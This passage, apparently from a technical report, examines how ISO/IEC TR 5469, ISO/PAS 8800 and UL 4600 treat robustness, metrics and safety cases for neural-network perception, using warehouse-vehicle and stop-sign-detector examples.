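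1. Does the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis? For the warehouse vehicle, these might include a worker stepping out from behind a rack and a worker lying on the floor.
2. Does the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk? The worker on the floor may be face up or face down, in bright or dim light, or half under a shelf.
3. Is the test data for each situation large and diverse enough to cover all possible states of the trained system?
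4. Do the results stay stable under variations that a person would place in the same group, scenario or use case?

For the first two, developers can describe each risk by attributes such as posture and light level, check that the test set contains images with those attributes, and look for bias in the other attributes. If every image of a person lying down shows the same aisle, for example, they can rebalance the set by collecting more images, generating some with a simulator, or removing others.

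Nobody could fully satisfy the third question. ISO/IEC TR 5469 states elsewhere that preparing enough test answers for all outcomes is infeasible within a development project. It advises basing the amount of test data partly on how much the safety function must reduce the risk.

The fourth question resembles the stability property in ISO/IEC 24029-2, except that human judgement rather than a distance ε sets its boundary. If the person in an image turns sideways, the new image lies outside any small ε of the original, but most people would place both in the same group. The question therefore covers more of the variation that matters in a warehouse, but a solver can't check it because "the same scenario" is not a mathematical expression.

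### Methods for the fourth question

ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists many methods for answering the fourth question. Some guard against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images instead of learning what they have in common. Developers can keep training and test data separate, if necessary by giving them to different teams. They can also use cross-validation, training the model several times on different parts of the data and testing it each time on the part left out.

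Other methods are meant to make the network itself more robust. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large parameter values. Dropout, one form of randomised training, switches off random parts of the network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. Developers can also train models of several sizes and choose a smaller one if it meets the other objectives, because large models can be excessively sensitive, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training images, such as rotated ones, and adversarial training adds images altered to cause errors.

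Developers can also measure robustness directly, for instance by finding a safe radius, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls "an emerging discipline". Or they can search for inputs that cause the network to make errors. With metamorphic testing, they can do this even when they don't know the correct output. For example, if a tester mirrors an image, the network should detect on the right every person it previously detected on the left. The last measures on the list are checks for data tampering and tools that help explain the model's behaviour.

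### The graded list in Annex C.5

Annex C.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 assigns robustness methods to low, middle and high requirements, and each level adds to the one below. The annex mainly quotes a quality guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Its list mixes methods that change a network with methods that produce evidence about it, so the table separates the two.

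| Requirements | Methods that change the network | Methods that produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Regularisation, randomised training, trying different model sizes | Cross-validation |
| Middle, in addition | Adversarial training, smoothing | Tests that generate or detect adversarial examples |
| High, in addition | Formally checked robust training and smoothing | Evaluation of the maximum safe radius |

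At the low level, the only evidence comes from cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back images from the same collection. If the collection contains no hazy images, the results will not show how the detector performs in haze. A developer could therefore complete the low-level list without altering any test images, even though the fourth question is about variation. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, general precautions are often sufficient for lower requirements, but numerical or formal analysis of stability is expected for high ones.

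Smoothing, at the middle level, averages the network's output over many randomly altered copies of an input, so that a small change to the original has less effect. Adversarial training solves two problems at once. Writing *w* for the network's parameters, *x* for a training image and *y* for its correct answer, developers choose *w* to minimise the average over all training images of

max over ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε of loss(*w*, *x′*, *y*)

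The loss measures error. In each round, the training program looks for the altered image *x′* within ε that causes the largest error, then adjusts *w* to reduce that error.

The two-input network from the earlier proofs shows why a record of adversarial training is not enough for an assessor. Its score is max(0, x1 − x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), it outputs "person" at 0.1 or above, and its maximum safe radius at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.15. Adversarial training with ε = 0.2 could find the input (0.8, 0.5), where the score is 0, and change the parameters to raise it. Suppose it halves the weight of the second term. The lowest score within ε of (0.8, 0.3) is then 0.45 − 2ε, so the maximum safe radius grows to 0.175, which is still less than the 0.2 used in training.

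The training has helped, but the network is still unstable at ε = 0.2, the size used in training. The change has also raised the score of every input for which the second term is above zero. Some of these inputs may contain no person, so the vehicle could make more needless stops. An assessor would need a measurement, such as the safe radius, to know how much robustness the training had added, and a separate test for false alarms.

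At the high level, developers evaluate that radius, but the list sets no minimum for it. A developer who found a radius of 0.001 would complete the step, as would one who found 0.1. Annex C.5 therefore grades how much work developers do but does not specify how robust the network must be.

The earlier standard IEC 61508 also prescribes stricter software methods at higher integrity levels, but that approach relies on long experience with the methods. ISO/IEC TR 5469 refers to "a robust body of knowledge" on avoiding systematic failures in conventional systems, but states in Annex C.5 that "ensuring robustness in machine learning is currently a difficult problem". It gives no evidence that a detector developed with the high-level methods will miss fewer people than one developed with the middle-level methods.

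Annex C also doesn't relate its three levels to the four safety integrity levels, so a developer whose protective stop has to meet integrity level 2 can't tell which row of the list applies. The methods in the top row also may not work on the networks that need them most. In its review of conventional software techniques, ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes formal proof as "hardly possible" for a whole AI application, and elsewhere it calls scaling robustness guarantees to large networks a challenge.

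### The warehouse robot in Annex B.3

Annex B.3 applies the scheme to an autonomous warehouse robot that carries materials. One part of the robot handles navigation and communication with the fleet management system. Another handles the safety functions, such as the emergency stop and the speed limit. Only the protective stop uses machine learning. Cameras send images to a neural network, which produces a depth image showing how far away things are. Other software converts this into a 3D view, checks for a safety violation and, if it finds one, signals the motor to stop. ISO/IEC TR 5469 puts the network and its depth image at usage level A1, and leaves the other components to existing standards.

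Following the three-stage principle, ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists six properties, with questions about each. One table marks the stages at which each property matters, and another gives a worked example. In the summary below, "output" means the processing stage.

| Property | Main questions | Stages marked | Worked out in a table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | What must the network do, and how many training images are enough? | All three | No |
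| Domain shift | What if the site differs from the training environment? | Training, output | No |
| Verifiability | How do developers assess performance, and how does this relate to existing sensor standards? | Training, output | At the output stage |
| Robustness | How well does the network cope with input changes caused by hardware, the environment, operations or ageing? | Data acquisition, output | No |
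| Interpretability | Can people understand the results, and do these match the safety requirements? | Training, output | No |
| Transparency ("explainability" in the document's table) | Do people understand the model's components and the reasons for its design? | Training | No |

The worked table for verifiability touches on the two neglected questions. It includes defining the range of inputs to evaluate and testing combinations of factors that single-factor tests would miss. Its compliance criteria include test plans, independently reviewed results and stopping criteria fixed in advance. But it has no entry for how far haze may shift a distance, or for what to do when the robot moves to a new building. The robustness row also leaves the training stage unmarked, although regularisation and adversarial training happen at that stage.

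Annex B.3 then concludes in two sentences that the same analysis applies to the other properties and identifies methods for each, so the technology is Class II. Its tables analyse only one of the 12 marked combinations of property and stage. The car example in Annex B.2, where a network detects pedestrians, has the same weakness. It also marks 12 combinations and analyses only one, the specification of the training data. The table for that combination covers matters such as how many people label each image, and lists manual curation and active learning as methods. It does not address whether small perturbations, malicious or not, can change the output, although the example includes that question.

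### Does the step to Class II hold?

The omission is understandable, since Annex B is an illustration and eleven more tables would have made it very long. The document describes robustness methods elsewhere, and a developer could use them to fill in the missing row. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes ten images a second, needs 1 metre to stop, and signals a stop when the estimated distance to a worker is 1.5 metres or less. It may travel 0.2 metres before the next image, which leaves a margin of 0.3 metres. A reasonable acceptance criterion is therefore that haze or lens dirt expected on the site must not increase the estimated distance by more than 0.3 metres. Testers can check this on altered images, at least for the perturbations they have thought of.

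Domain shift is harder to address. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes ways to reduce it, such as more varied training data, and ways to detect it in use. But according to its clause on monitors, engineers typically can't verify how a model behaves on out-of-distribution inputs. A developer can still claim Class II by keeping the robot within tested conditions or adding other protection. The claim then depends on these measures as well as the network, and the example includes no analysis of the measures.

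A more basic problem is that Annex B.3 specifies no target failure rate for the protective stop. The definition of Class II refers to methods that achieve the "necessary risk reduction", so someone has to show that the methods together reach the target, as well as name a method for each property. A detector could reasonably be Class II for a function with a modest target and Class III for one that may fail only once in ten million hours. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is consistent with this view, since it acknowledges that the effectiveness of the additional methods varies between applications and usage levels.

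The result for this robot also doesn't automatically apply to a network that recognises people. A depth network's task has a physical definition, because testers can place an object at a known distance and compare the estimate with a tape measure. Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469 cites existing sensor standards that reduce person detection to similar measurements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a tolerance. It contrasts this with the goal of detecting every pedestrian on a road, where developers would have to define all possible cases, including a person in a wheelchair. A person detector has that harder task, so its developer needs a stronger argument for Class II than the one in Annex B.3.

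### From guidance to requirements: ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is guidance and contains no pass marks. Most of its sentences describe activities in the present tense, such as "metrics are established", so it is often unclear whether a sentence describes common practice or a recommendation. Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes the document as a foundation for the future ISO/IEC TS 22440.

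The new series began as a proposal for a single set of requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, it was proposed because general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The notice adds that ISO/PAS 8800 had already drawn on the technical report. On 6 May 2024, the committee deleted the single project, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and registered separate parts for requirements and guidance. A third part covers examples. According to BSI, a joint group of experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing the series.

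| Part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Content | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered as a project (stage 20.00), 6 May 2024 |
| 2 | Guidance | Registered as a project (stage 20.00), 6 May 2024 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft, comment period closed (stage 30.60), 11 April 2026 |

The stages for the first two parts come from ISO/IEC's project entries for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* and *Part 2*. Those entries list nothing after registration, so the drafts may have advanced since. *Part 3* contains the examples. None of the three parts has been published, so developers can't yet claim conformity with them.

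The committee has announced no changes on robustness. According to BSI, Part 3 has the same scope as the original project. The scopes of Parts 2 and 3 do include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, whereas ISO/IEC TR 5469 explicitly excludes how to control malicious action arising from such threats. This difference could lead to more attention to adversarial inputs, but the scopes specify no test or threshold.

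Part 1 would address the main criticism of Annex C.5 if it tied robustness results as well as methods to safety integrity levels. Part 3 could help assessors by including one complete robustness analysis, with a stated perturbation, a measured result and a limit derived from the machine's stopping distance.

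## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks: an input space, safety requirements and an assurance argument

ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains advice for every industry. ISO's committee for road vehicles adapted much of that advice for cars in ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) and added requirements that a developer can claim to meet. Developers have to define the inputs a network may receive, derive safety requirements for the network, test it against them, and argue in writing, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Hardly any of ISO/PAS 8800's own requirements specify how well a network must perform.

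ISO/PAS 8800 covers any AI in series-production road vehicles that could affect safety, including AI that isn't used for recognition, such as an engine controller that tunes its own performance. It does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside detector that sends data to cars, but its scope allows developers of such equipment to use it as a reference where their own field has no guidance.

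People working on factory machines cite it for a similar reason. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, follow the ISO/PAS 8800 procedure to develop a network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. They found that machinery standards set the same requirements for AI as for conventional software but give little help with choosing models, methods or metrics. Borrowing the car industry's procedure is sensible, but a warehouse vehicle maker that does so can't claim conformity.

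### How it builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, covers systematic faults and random hardware faults. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies in systems that depend on sensing their surroundings correctly. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends both standards for AI. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* how the three standards fit together. In a car that brakes for pedestrians, ISO 26262 would cover the brakes, the computer and any ordinary code that resizes the camera images, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the trained network. ISO 21448 would also apply, because the braking function relies on a camera.

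ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers carry it out for the whole vehicle under the older standards, then pass safety requirements to the team developing the network. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this arrangement for assuming that someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the network. The paper argues that this can't be taken for granted for level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request.

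According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 sets no fixed targets because AI has so many uses, and changes so quickly, that the committee considered it impossible to write detailed requirements for processes or products. The committee concentrated instead on principles for building a separate argument for each project.

### The chain of requirements

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, quotes the main "shall" provisions and applies many of them to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York. The table summarizes the provisions.

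| Step | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Input space | Refine its definition until it is detailed enough to start the AI safety lifecycle |
| Safety requirements | Trace each one to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of functional insufficiency; justify why they are reasonable |
| Reporting | Tell the vehicle team which requirements the AI system does not fully meet, and which it meets in only part of the input space |
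| Design | Justify the choice of AI technology; define measures against its errors; assess differences between the development computer and the one in the vehicle |
| Data | Analyse the datasets for gaps that could violate a safety requirement; write dataset requirements that address them |
| Verification | Test the components and the integrated AI system; give every component test a pass/fail criterion; cover the safety requirements within the input space |
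| Validation | Confirm that the AI system meets its allocated safety requirements once it is in the vehicle |

"Input space" is the ISO/PAS 8800 term for the domain. Hawkins divides it into a semantic part, which describes the world the vehicle drives in, and a syntactic part, which describes the data, such as image size and resolution. The phrase "a person crouching behind a rack" belongs to the semantic part.

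The reporting duty does the most to limit distribution shift. If a detector finds people at 30 metres in daylight but only at 15 metres in dim light, its developers must report this. The vehicle team can then lower the speed in dim light, add another kind of sensor or keep the vehicle out of dark areas. Skoglund and colleagues list unsuitable data and a limited ability to generalise to new conditions among the reasons a network may miss its requirements, but developers can only report the gaps they have found.

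The assurance argument starts from a claim, such as "the network detects stop signs well enough for this vehicle", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on such arguments, including a section on combining numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. Kurzidem and colleagues consider qualitative reasoning necessary because testing yields limited data about a network whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

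### Robustness, generalisation and metrics

Clause 9.5 covers safety requirements for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, including managing uncertainty, refining the input space, restricting output insufficiencies, and designing metrics and thresholds. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the input space, the results of safety analyses, insufficiencies found in operation, and "AI safety properties" among the recommended starting points for these requirements. Robustness is one of these properties. Kurzidem and colleagues note that developers describe AI safety properties conceptually, without the formal definitions found in ISO/IEC 24029-2.

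Much of the specific material on robustness is in annexes marked "informative", which contain no requirements. In the final draft, Annex G has sections on out-of-distribution data, distribution shift, robust learning and data augmentation. Annex H lists typical performance metrics. A developer who writes "the network must tolerate haze" as a safety requirement has to verify it, but no clause that Hawkins quotes specifies how much haze the network must tolerate or which metric to use.

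The verification clause uses test methods from ISO 26262, such as dividing inputs into equivalence classes and testing at boundary values. For the warehouse detector, one class could be "people crouching in dim light", and a boundary value could be the faintest light allowed on the site. These methods work less well for a neural network, because a few tests can represent a class only if the network behaves the same way across the whole class. It may detect one crouching worker and miss another for reasons no tester can see.

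Developers therefore need evidence that the network generalises, meaning that it performs well on data it has never seen. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call this the central aim of machine learning, but concede that nobody can collect every input a vehicle's camera might record. The verification clause requires "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", which for a network means confidence in how it will behave on images that were never tested.

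### A stop-sign detector: from missed signs to one score

Hawkins's example concerns a self-driving car in Britain. Software cleans up the camera images, a network draws a box around each traffic sign and labels it, and a decision component combines the results from many frames with other data before it acts. An analysis of the vehicle produces three safety requirements for stop signs:

- The network must detect a sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
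- Where there is no sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement needs rewording because, taken literally, it allows a false detection in 99 frames out of 100. Hawkins presumably means that the network must avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames.

Hawkins bases the 95% figure on a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of frames that the decision component needs, but the example gives neither the permitted number nor the calculation. A network that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also averages 95%, and the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. Hawkins could reply that the figure applies to each sign separately, but that requirement is much stricter, and testers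 would have to report results sign by sign.

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into a score, the mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. A lower confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas over all object classes. A report counts as correct only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true box, as measured by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

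An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee the 95% detection rate in the first safety requirement. A network that detects 91% of the signs with no false alarms, but misses the other 9% at every threshold, has an average precision of 0.91. It passes, although it misses almost twice as many signs as the requirement allows.

The position requirement can fail in the same way. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box, and a sign 80 metres away is 20 pixels wide. If the predicted box is 19 pixels wide, the car places the sign about 4 metres too far away. The predicted and true boxes still overlap by 0.90, which would count as a good match in most tests.

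Hawkins acknowledges that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements, including the one on distance, but the example does not include this justification. The simplest remedy would be to use the composite score only to compare candidate networks, then test the chosen network against each requirement separately at the confidence threshold the car will use. Research on pedestrian detection has moved towards separating kinds of error. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks* sorts detection errors into categories and introduces a miss rate based on those categories.

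### German images for a British car

The network must reach its score across six features of the environment: rain and fog (each none, low, medium or high), glare (none, or at 0, 30 or 60 degrees), ambient light (normal, bright or dark), how much of the sign is hidden (none, 10% or 50%) and damage to the sign (none, minor or severe). Hawkins turns these into dataset requirements and checks them against about 52,000 images from German roads.

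| Dataset requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and the resolution identical |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Developers removed German signs that do not apply |
| Each box encloses the whole sign, even a partly hidden one | Staff received training, and reviewers checked random samples |
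| Equal numbers of samples for each sign in the UK regulations | Developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the plentiful speed-limit signs |
| Samples for every viable combination of the six features | Developers added synthetic images, since high levels of rain were too rare |

Removing German signs does not add the missing British ones. British give-way signs, for example, carry words that German ones lack. British traffic also keeps to the left, so most signs appear on the opposite side of the image from those in German training images.

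The requirements concern stop signs, which are red octagons with the word "STOP" in both countries, and Hawkins presents the example as one iteration of a process that would normally repeat many times. These points are a fair defence of the sign itself but not of its surroundings. Hawkins's note on the first dataset requirement mentions the camera's mounting position, but the check in the table covers only performance and resolution.

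Hawkins's network is a YOLO ("you only look once") network. To save computing time, the developers start from one trained for an autonomous truck. They train many candidates and choose the one with the best trade-off between missing signs and detecting signs that aren't there. Hawkins acknowledges that YOLO networks are hard to generalise to open environments, and the developers change the training method to improve generalisation.

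### The haze test and DeepCert

Separate staff assemble the verification images, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Fog is especially hard for the car's camera, so the aim is to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The test method comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It changes the value *x* of every pixel to

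*x′* = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*

where *C* is the colour of the haze and ε its level, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for a blank one. The chosen network keeps its score of at least 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

At that level every contrast in the image is half as strong. Hawkins does not relate the figure to the four levels of fog or to what human drivers can see, but it can be roughly converted to a visibility distance. In uniform fog, contrast shrinks by the same proportion with each metre, and meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. A haze level of 0.5 at 80 metres then corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility were 100 metres, the level at 80 metres would be about 0.91, and the car would have to come within 23 metres of the sign before the level fell to 0.5. The test therefore supports driving in light fog, or driving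 slowly in thicker fog. A suitable response, which Hawkins mentions, is to renegotiate the requirements so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog.

The artificial fog raises another doubt, because the developers also used simple mathematical models of fog to create training images. If the test images came from a similar formula, the network may have learned to handle a uniform white haze, which real fog rarely resembles. Skoglund and colleagues insist that developers validate synthetic data against real data, and a few hundred photographs taken in fog would do much to resolve the doubt.

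DeepCert was designed for image classifiers, which label a picture that has already been cropped, whereas a detector must first find the object. Paterson and colleagues tested it on 32-by-32-pixel images of seven kinds of German speed-limit sign and on CIFAR-10, a general image collection. One of their speed-sign classifiers is labelled 3B, and Hawkins's selected network is called "Model 3b", a name the example does not explain. If the haze curve came from the earlier classifier, it would show only how often that classifier told speed limits apart, not how well a network finds stop signs.

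A defender could answer that DeepCert's testing method works with any network, since testers need only add haze, run the network and count the errors, which for a detector would be missed signs. Formal verification is harder to apply to other networks. Paterson and colleagues ran proofs only on small ReLU networks, with 30 images for each. Hawkins describes DeepCert as a source of both test and formal evidence, but the reported result is a single curve, which is best treated as test evidence.

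Testing can miss errors that a proof tool finds, as one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck shows. Testing indicated that the classifier recognised the truck up to a haze level of 0.365, but the proof tool found that it mistook the truck for a car at 0.0723. The classifier was right again from about 0.18. The testing program missed the error because it halved its search range at each step. After finding an error at 0.5 and a correct answer at 0.25, it never tested levels below 0.25.

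Paterson and colleagues also found that resistance to tiny pixel changes is a poor predictor of resistance to haze. For one speed sign, classifier 1B withstood pixel changes three times as large as 1A did, but 1A withstood more haze. A developer who had measured only the maximum safe radius would have chosen 1B, the wrong network for a foggy road.

The six features do not include adversarial patches. The nearest are obscuration and damage, but an optimised pattern can impair detection far more than mud covering the same area. The likely reply is that deliberate attacks belong to security standards, though that division raises its own questions.

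### If the object were a person

Regulations specify the shape, colour and lettering of a stop sign, but no comparable specification exists for a person. Kurzidem and colleagues see a paradox here, since machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification. They describe people indirectly, through limits in the operational design domain such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and take human dimensions from a standard on body measurements. To cover people, Hawkins's list of features would need to add posture, clothing and carried objects and drop "damage".

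Merging rare classes would also become dangerous. For a car that has to stop at junctions, it hardly matters whether a warning sign shows a deer or a toad. But if developers merged people in wheelchairs and people lying on the floor into one class to balance the class sizes, good results on the first group could hide failures on the second.

The warehouse vehicle also has less time to detect a worker than a car has to detect a stop sign. The sign stays still as the car approaches, so the decision component receives many frames. The warehouse vehicle travels 0.2 metres between images and needs 1 metre to stop, so a worker who steps out 1.3 metres ahead appears in at most two images before it is too late to brake. With a 95% detection rate per image and independent errors, the network would miss the worker in both images about once in 400 such encounters. The target for safety integrity level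 2 was about one miss in ten million.

False alarms may matter less for a robot arm than for a car. A car that brakes for a sign that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision, whereas a robot arm that stops for a person who isn't there mostly loses working time. The arm's developers can therefore accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

Kurzidem and colleagues begin with a single requirement, that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. They consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the network from this one, and recommend refining the network's requirements over repeated rounds of development. An assessor may worry that this refinement will lower the requirements to whatever the network achieves. The approach is defensible if the acceptable collision risk stays fixed, only the share assigned to the network changes, and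 other protective measures make up the difference.

Worked examples exist for detecting people. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020) addressed this harder case before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies a related method from the University of York to an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians.

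### What will follow ISO/PAS 8800

ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since 10 February 2026. The original plan was to replace it with several parts that would also be publicly available specifications. On 16 March 2026, the committee abandoned the proposal for Part 2 of *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (stage 00.98).

ISO had already received a proposal on 3 March for a full International Standard setting out general requirements. On 7 October it registered Part 2 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* as a project, together with Part 1 on definitions and concepts. The committee was evidently now aiming for a more authoritative type of document.

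The new Part 2 will contain requirements that apply to any AI technology. Later parts may refine them for particular methods such as machine learning, so developers of neural detectors could wait longer for the provisions most relevant to them. A technical report with car examples is also under way, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project notice dated June 2026. The report could give a more complete analysis than the stop-sign example, but a technical report can't add requirements. Under ISO's six-year limit, the present document can remain in force until December 2030.

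## What UL 4600 asks: a safety case that confronts known weaknesses of machine learning

UL 4600 requires a safety case, an argument that covers the whole vehicle and whatever else its safety depends on, such as maintenance, roads and any cloud service that plans its route. This is broader than the argument ISO/PAS 8800 requires, which is about the AI inside a car. By UL 4600's definition, a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

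UL 4600 grew out of a talk at a UL event in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* names Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University as the lead technical contributor. The first edition appeared in April 2020. The third and current edition, UL (2023), has 291 pages.

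UL 4600 doesn't set a miss rate. It also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or mandate any particular technology, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that the aim was to standardise the safety case and not the product.

### Prompts and their grades

Each clause contains a requirement followed by a list of "prompt elements", or topics for the safety case to address. Koopman describes these as "Did you think of that?" questions. The topics include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road.

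The prompts have four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists "pitfall" as a further class. UL requires developers to consider every prompt, whatever its grade, and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. They may exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain, but must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk.

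*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the prompt on adding up risks; the other examples below come from Ratiu and colleagues. Safety performance indicators measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

| Prompt | Grade | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4.3.2 | Required | Using safety performance indicators for aspects that are difficult to reproduce |
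| 5.6.1.3 | Highly recommended | Measuring the organisation's safety culture |
| 6.1.1.3.a | Highly recommended | Adding up the risks of the whole product |
| 6.5.1.3 | Highly recommended | Predicting the remaining risk from early warning signs, then comparing the prediction with actual incidents |
| 14.6.2.2 | Required | Considering whether a software update calls for new indicators |

UL illustrates the rule on exclusions with snow. A developer who excludes snow must still plan for snow that nobody forecast. The safety case could argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and show that snow is rare enough at that location for occasional stops to be acceptable. A manufacturer that excludes dark aisles for the warehouse vehicle would have to explain what happens if the lights fail while the vehicle is in an aisle.

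This rule addresses part of the distribution-shift objection, because the developer has to show that encounters outside the declared domain are rare or that the vehicle responds to them safely. Koopman and Widen explain that this matters more without a driver, because an autonomous vehicle has to enforce its own limits, whereas an aircraft has a pilot who is supposed to avoid extreme weather.

### Machine learning and perception

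*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports that sections 8.3 to 8.5 of UL 4600 cover sensing, perception and machine learning. The review used the December 2019 voting version (UL, 2019), which is nearly identical to the first edition. In that version, clause 8.4.1 requires the developer to support the claim that perception performs acceptably. The evidence must include at least a false-negative rate, for objects the system misses, and a false-positive rate, for objects it reports that aren't there. Other relevant metrics are optional. UL revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in 2022, so the current wording may differ.

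The scope of the third edition covers several known weaknesses of neural detectors. The questions in the last column are examples for the warehouse vehicle.

| Weakness | Matter within the scope of UL 4600 | Question for the warehouse detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the operational design domain | Unstructured environments, and the risks of excluding conditions | What if a delivery blocks the marked lane? |
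| Poor training or test data | Inaccurate, incomplete or biased data | Do the images include people in wheelchairs? |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | Inaccurate or misleading sensor data | Could dirt on the lens hide a worker? |
| Rare objects and unusual people | New types of object and changes in behaviour during the product's life | Does it detect someone carrying a large panel? |
| Malicious inputs | Malicious physical acts, foreseeable misuse and a security plan | What if someone wears a printed pattern? |

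One of UL's examples is a fire scene where a crowd has spilled into the street. Rescue crews, victims and onlookers ignore normal traffic patterns, and injured people call for driverless taxis. The safety case has to show that the vehicle won't make the situation worse, but UL doesn't require the vehicle to provide its full service.

UL 4600 addresses small input changes less directly. Inaccurate sensor data is a fault in the input, but a brittle network can fail on data that is accurate to within the camera's normal tolerance. The two rates in clause 8.4.1 would not reveal this brittleness, although a developer could report the maximum safe radius as one of the "other relevant metrics".

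A printed pattern on a shirt seems to fall under both misleading sensor data and malicious physical acts. UL explicitly includes physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, in the standard's scope. It leaves out the details of information security, except for the security plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles.

A warehouse developer would have to extend the lists of prompts. The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) used light road vehicles as its example and did not try to provide extensive prompts for other applications. The third edition added material on trucks. UL considers the lists incomplete and expects design teams to add to them, so a developer must still consider people lying under shelves even without a prompt about them.

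### Safety performance indicators

A safety case may be wrong from the start or become wrong when the site changes. UL 4600 therefore requires it to include safety performance indicators (SPIs). The first edition described these only as performance metrics related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed a stricter definition, which Ratiu and colleagues quote as the standard's own. Under this definition, an SPI is a measured value with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case.

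Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera with 1% false negatives. That figure alone is not an SPI, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle operates. Once the developer sets a threshold and links it to a claim, a value that violates the threshold means the claim is false. The developer then needs to fix the safety case and perhaps the vehicle.

Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as people whom one sensor missed but another detected. A note in the standard (16.2.2.6.2) rules out relying on lagging indicators alone.

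If the warehouse runs 100 vehicles for 20 hours a day and each vehicle encounters ten people an hour, the fleet has 20,000 encounters a day. At the target of one miss in ten million, it would miss someone about once in 500 days. If the true rate were ten times worse, it would miss someone about every 50 days, so there would typically have been two misses after 100 days. A fleet that met the target would have that many less than 2% of the time, so the indicator would reveal the problem, but only after two workers had been in danger.

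A leading indicator can show a problem much faster. If each vehicle has two cameras, and one camera alone misses one person in a thousand, the fleet would record about 20 such misses a day. A rise to 40 would be noticeable almost immediately. But the vehicle can record a miss only if the other camera detects the person. If a crouching posture or an adversarial patch causes both cameras to miss someone, the indicator stays at its normal level.

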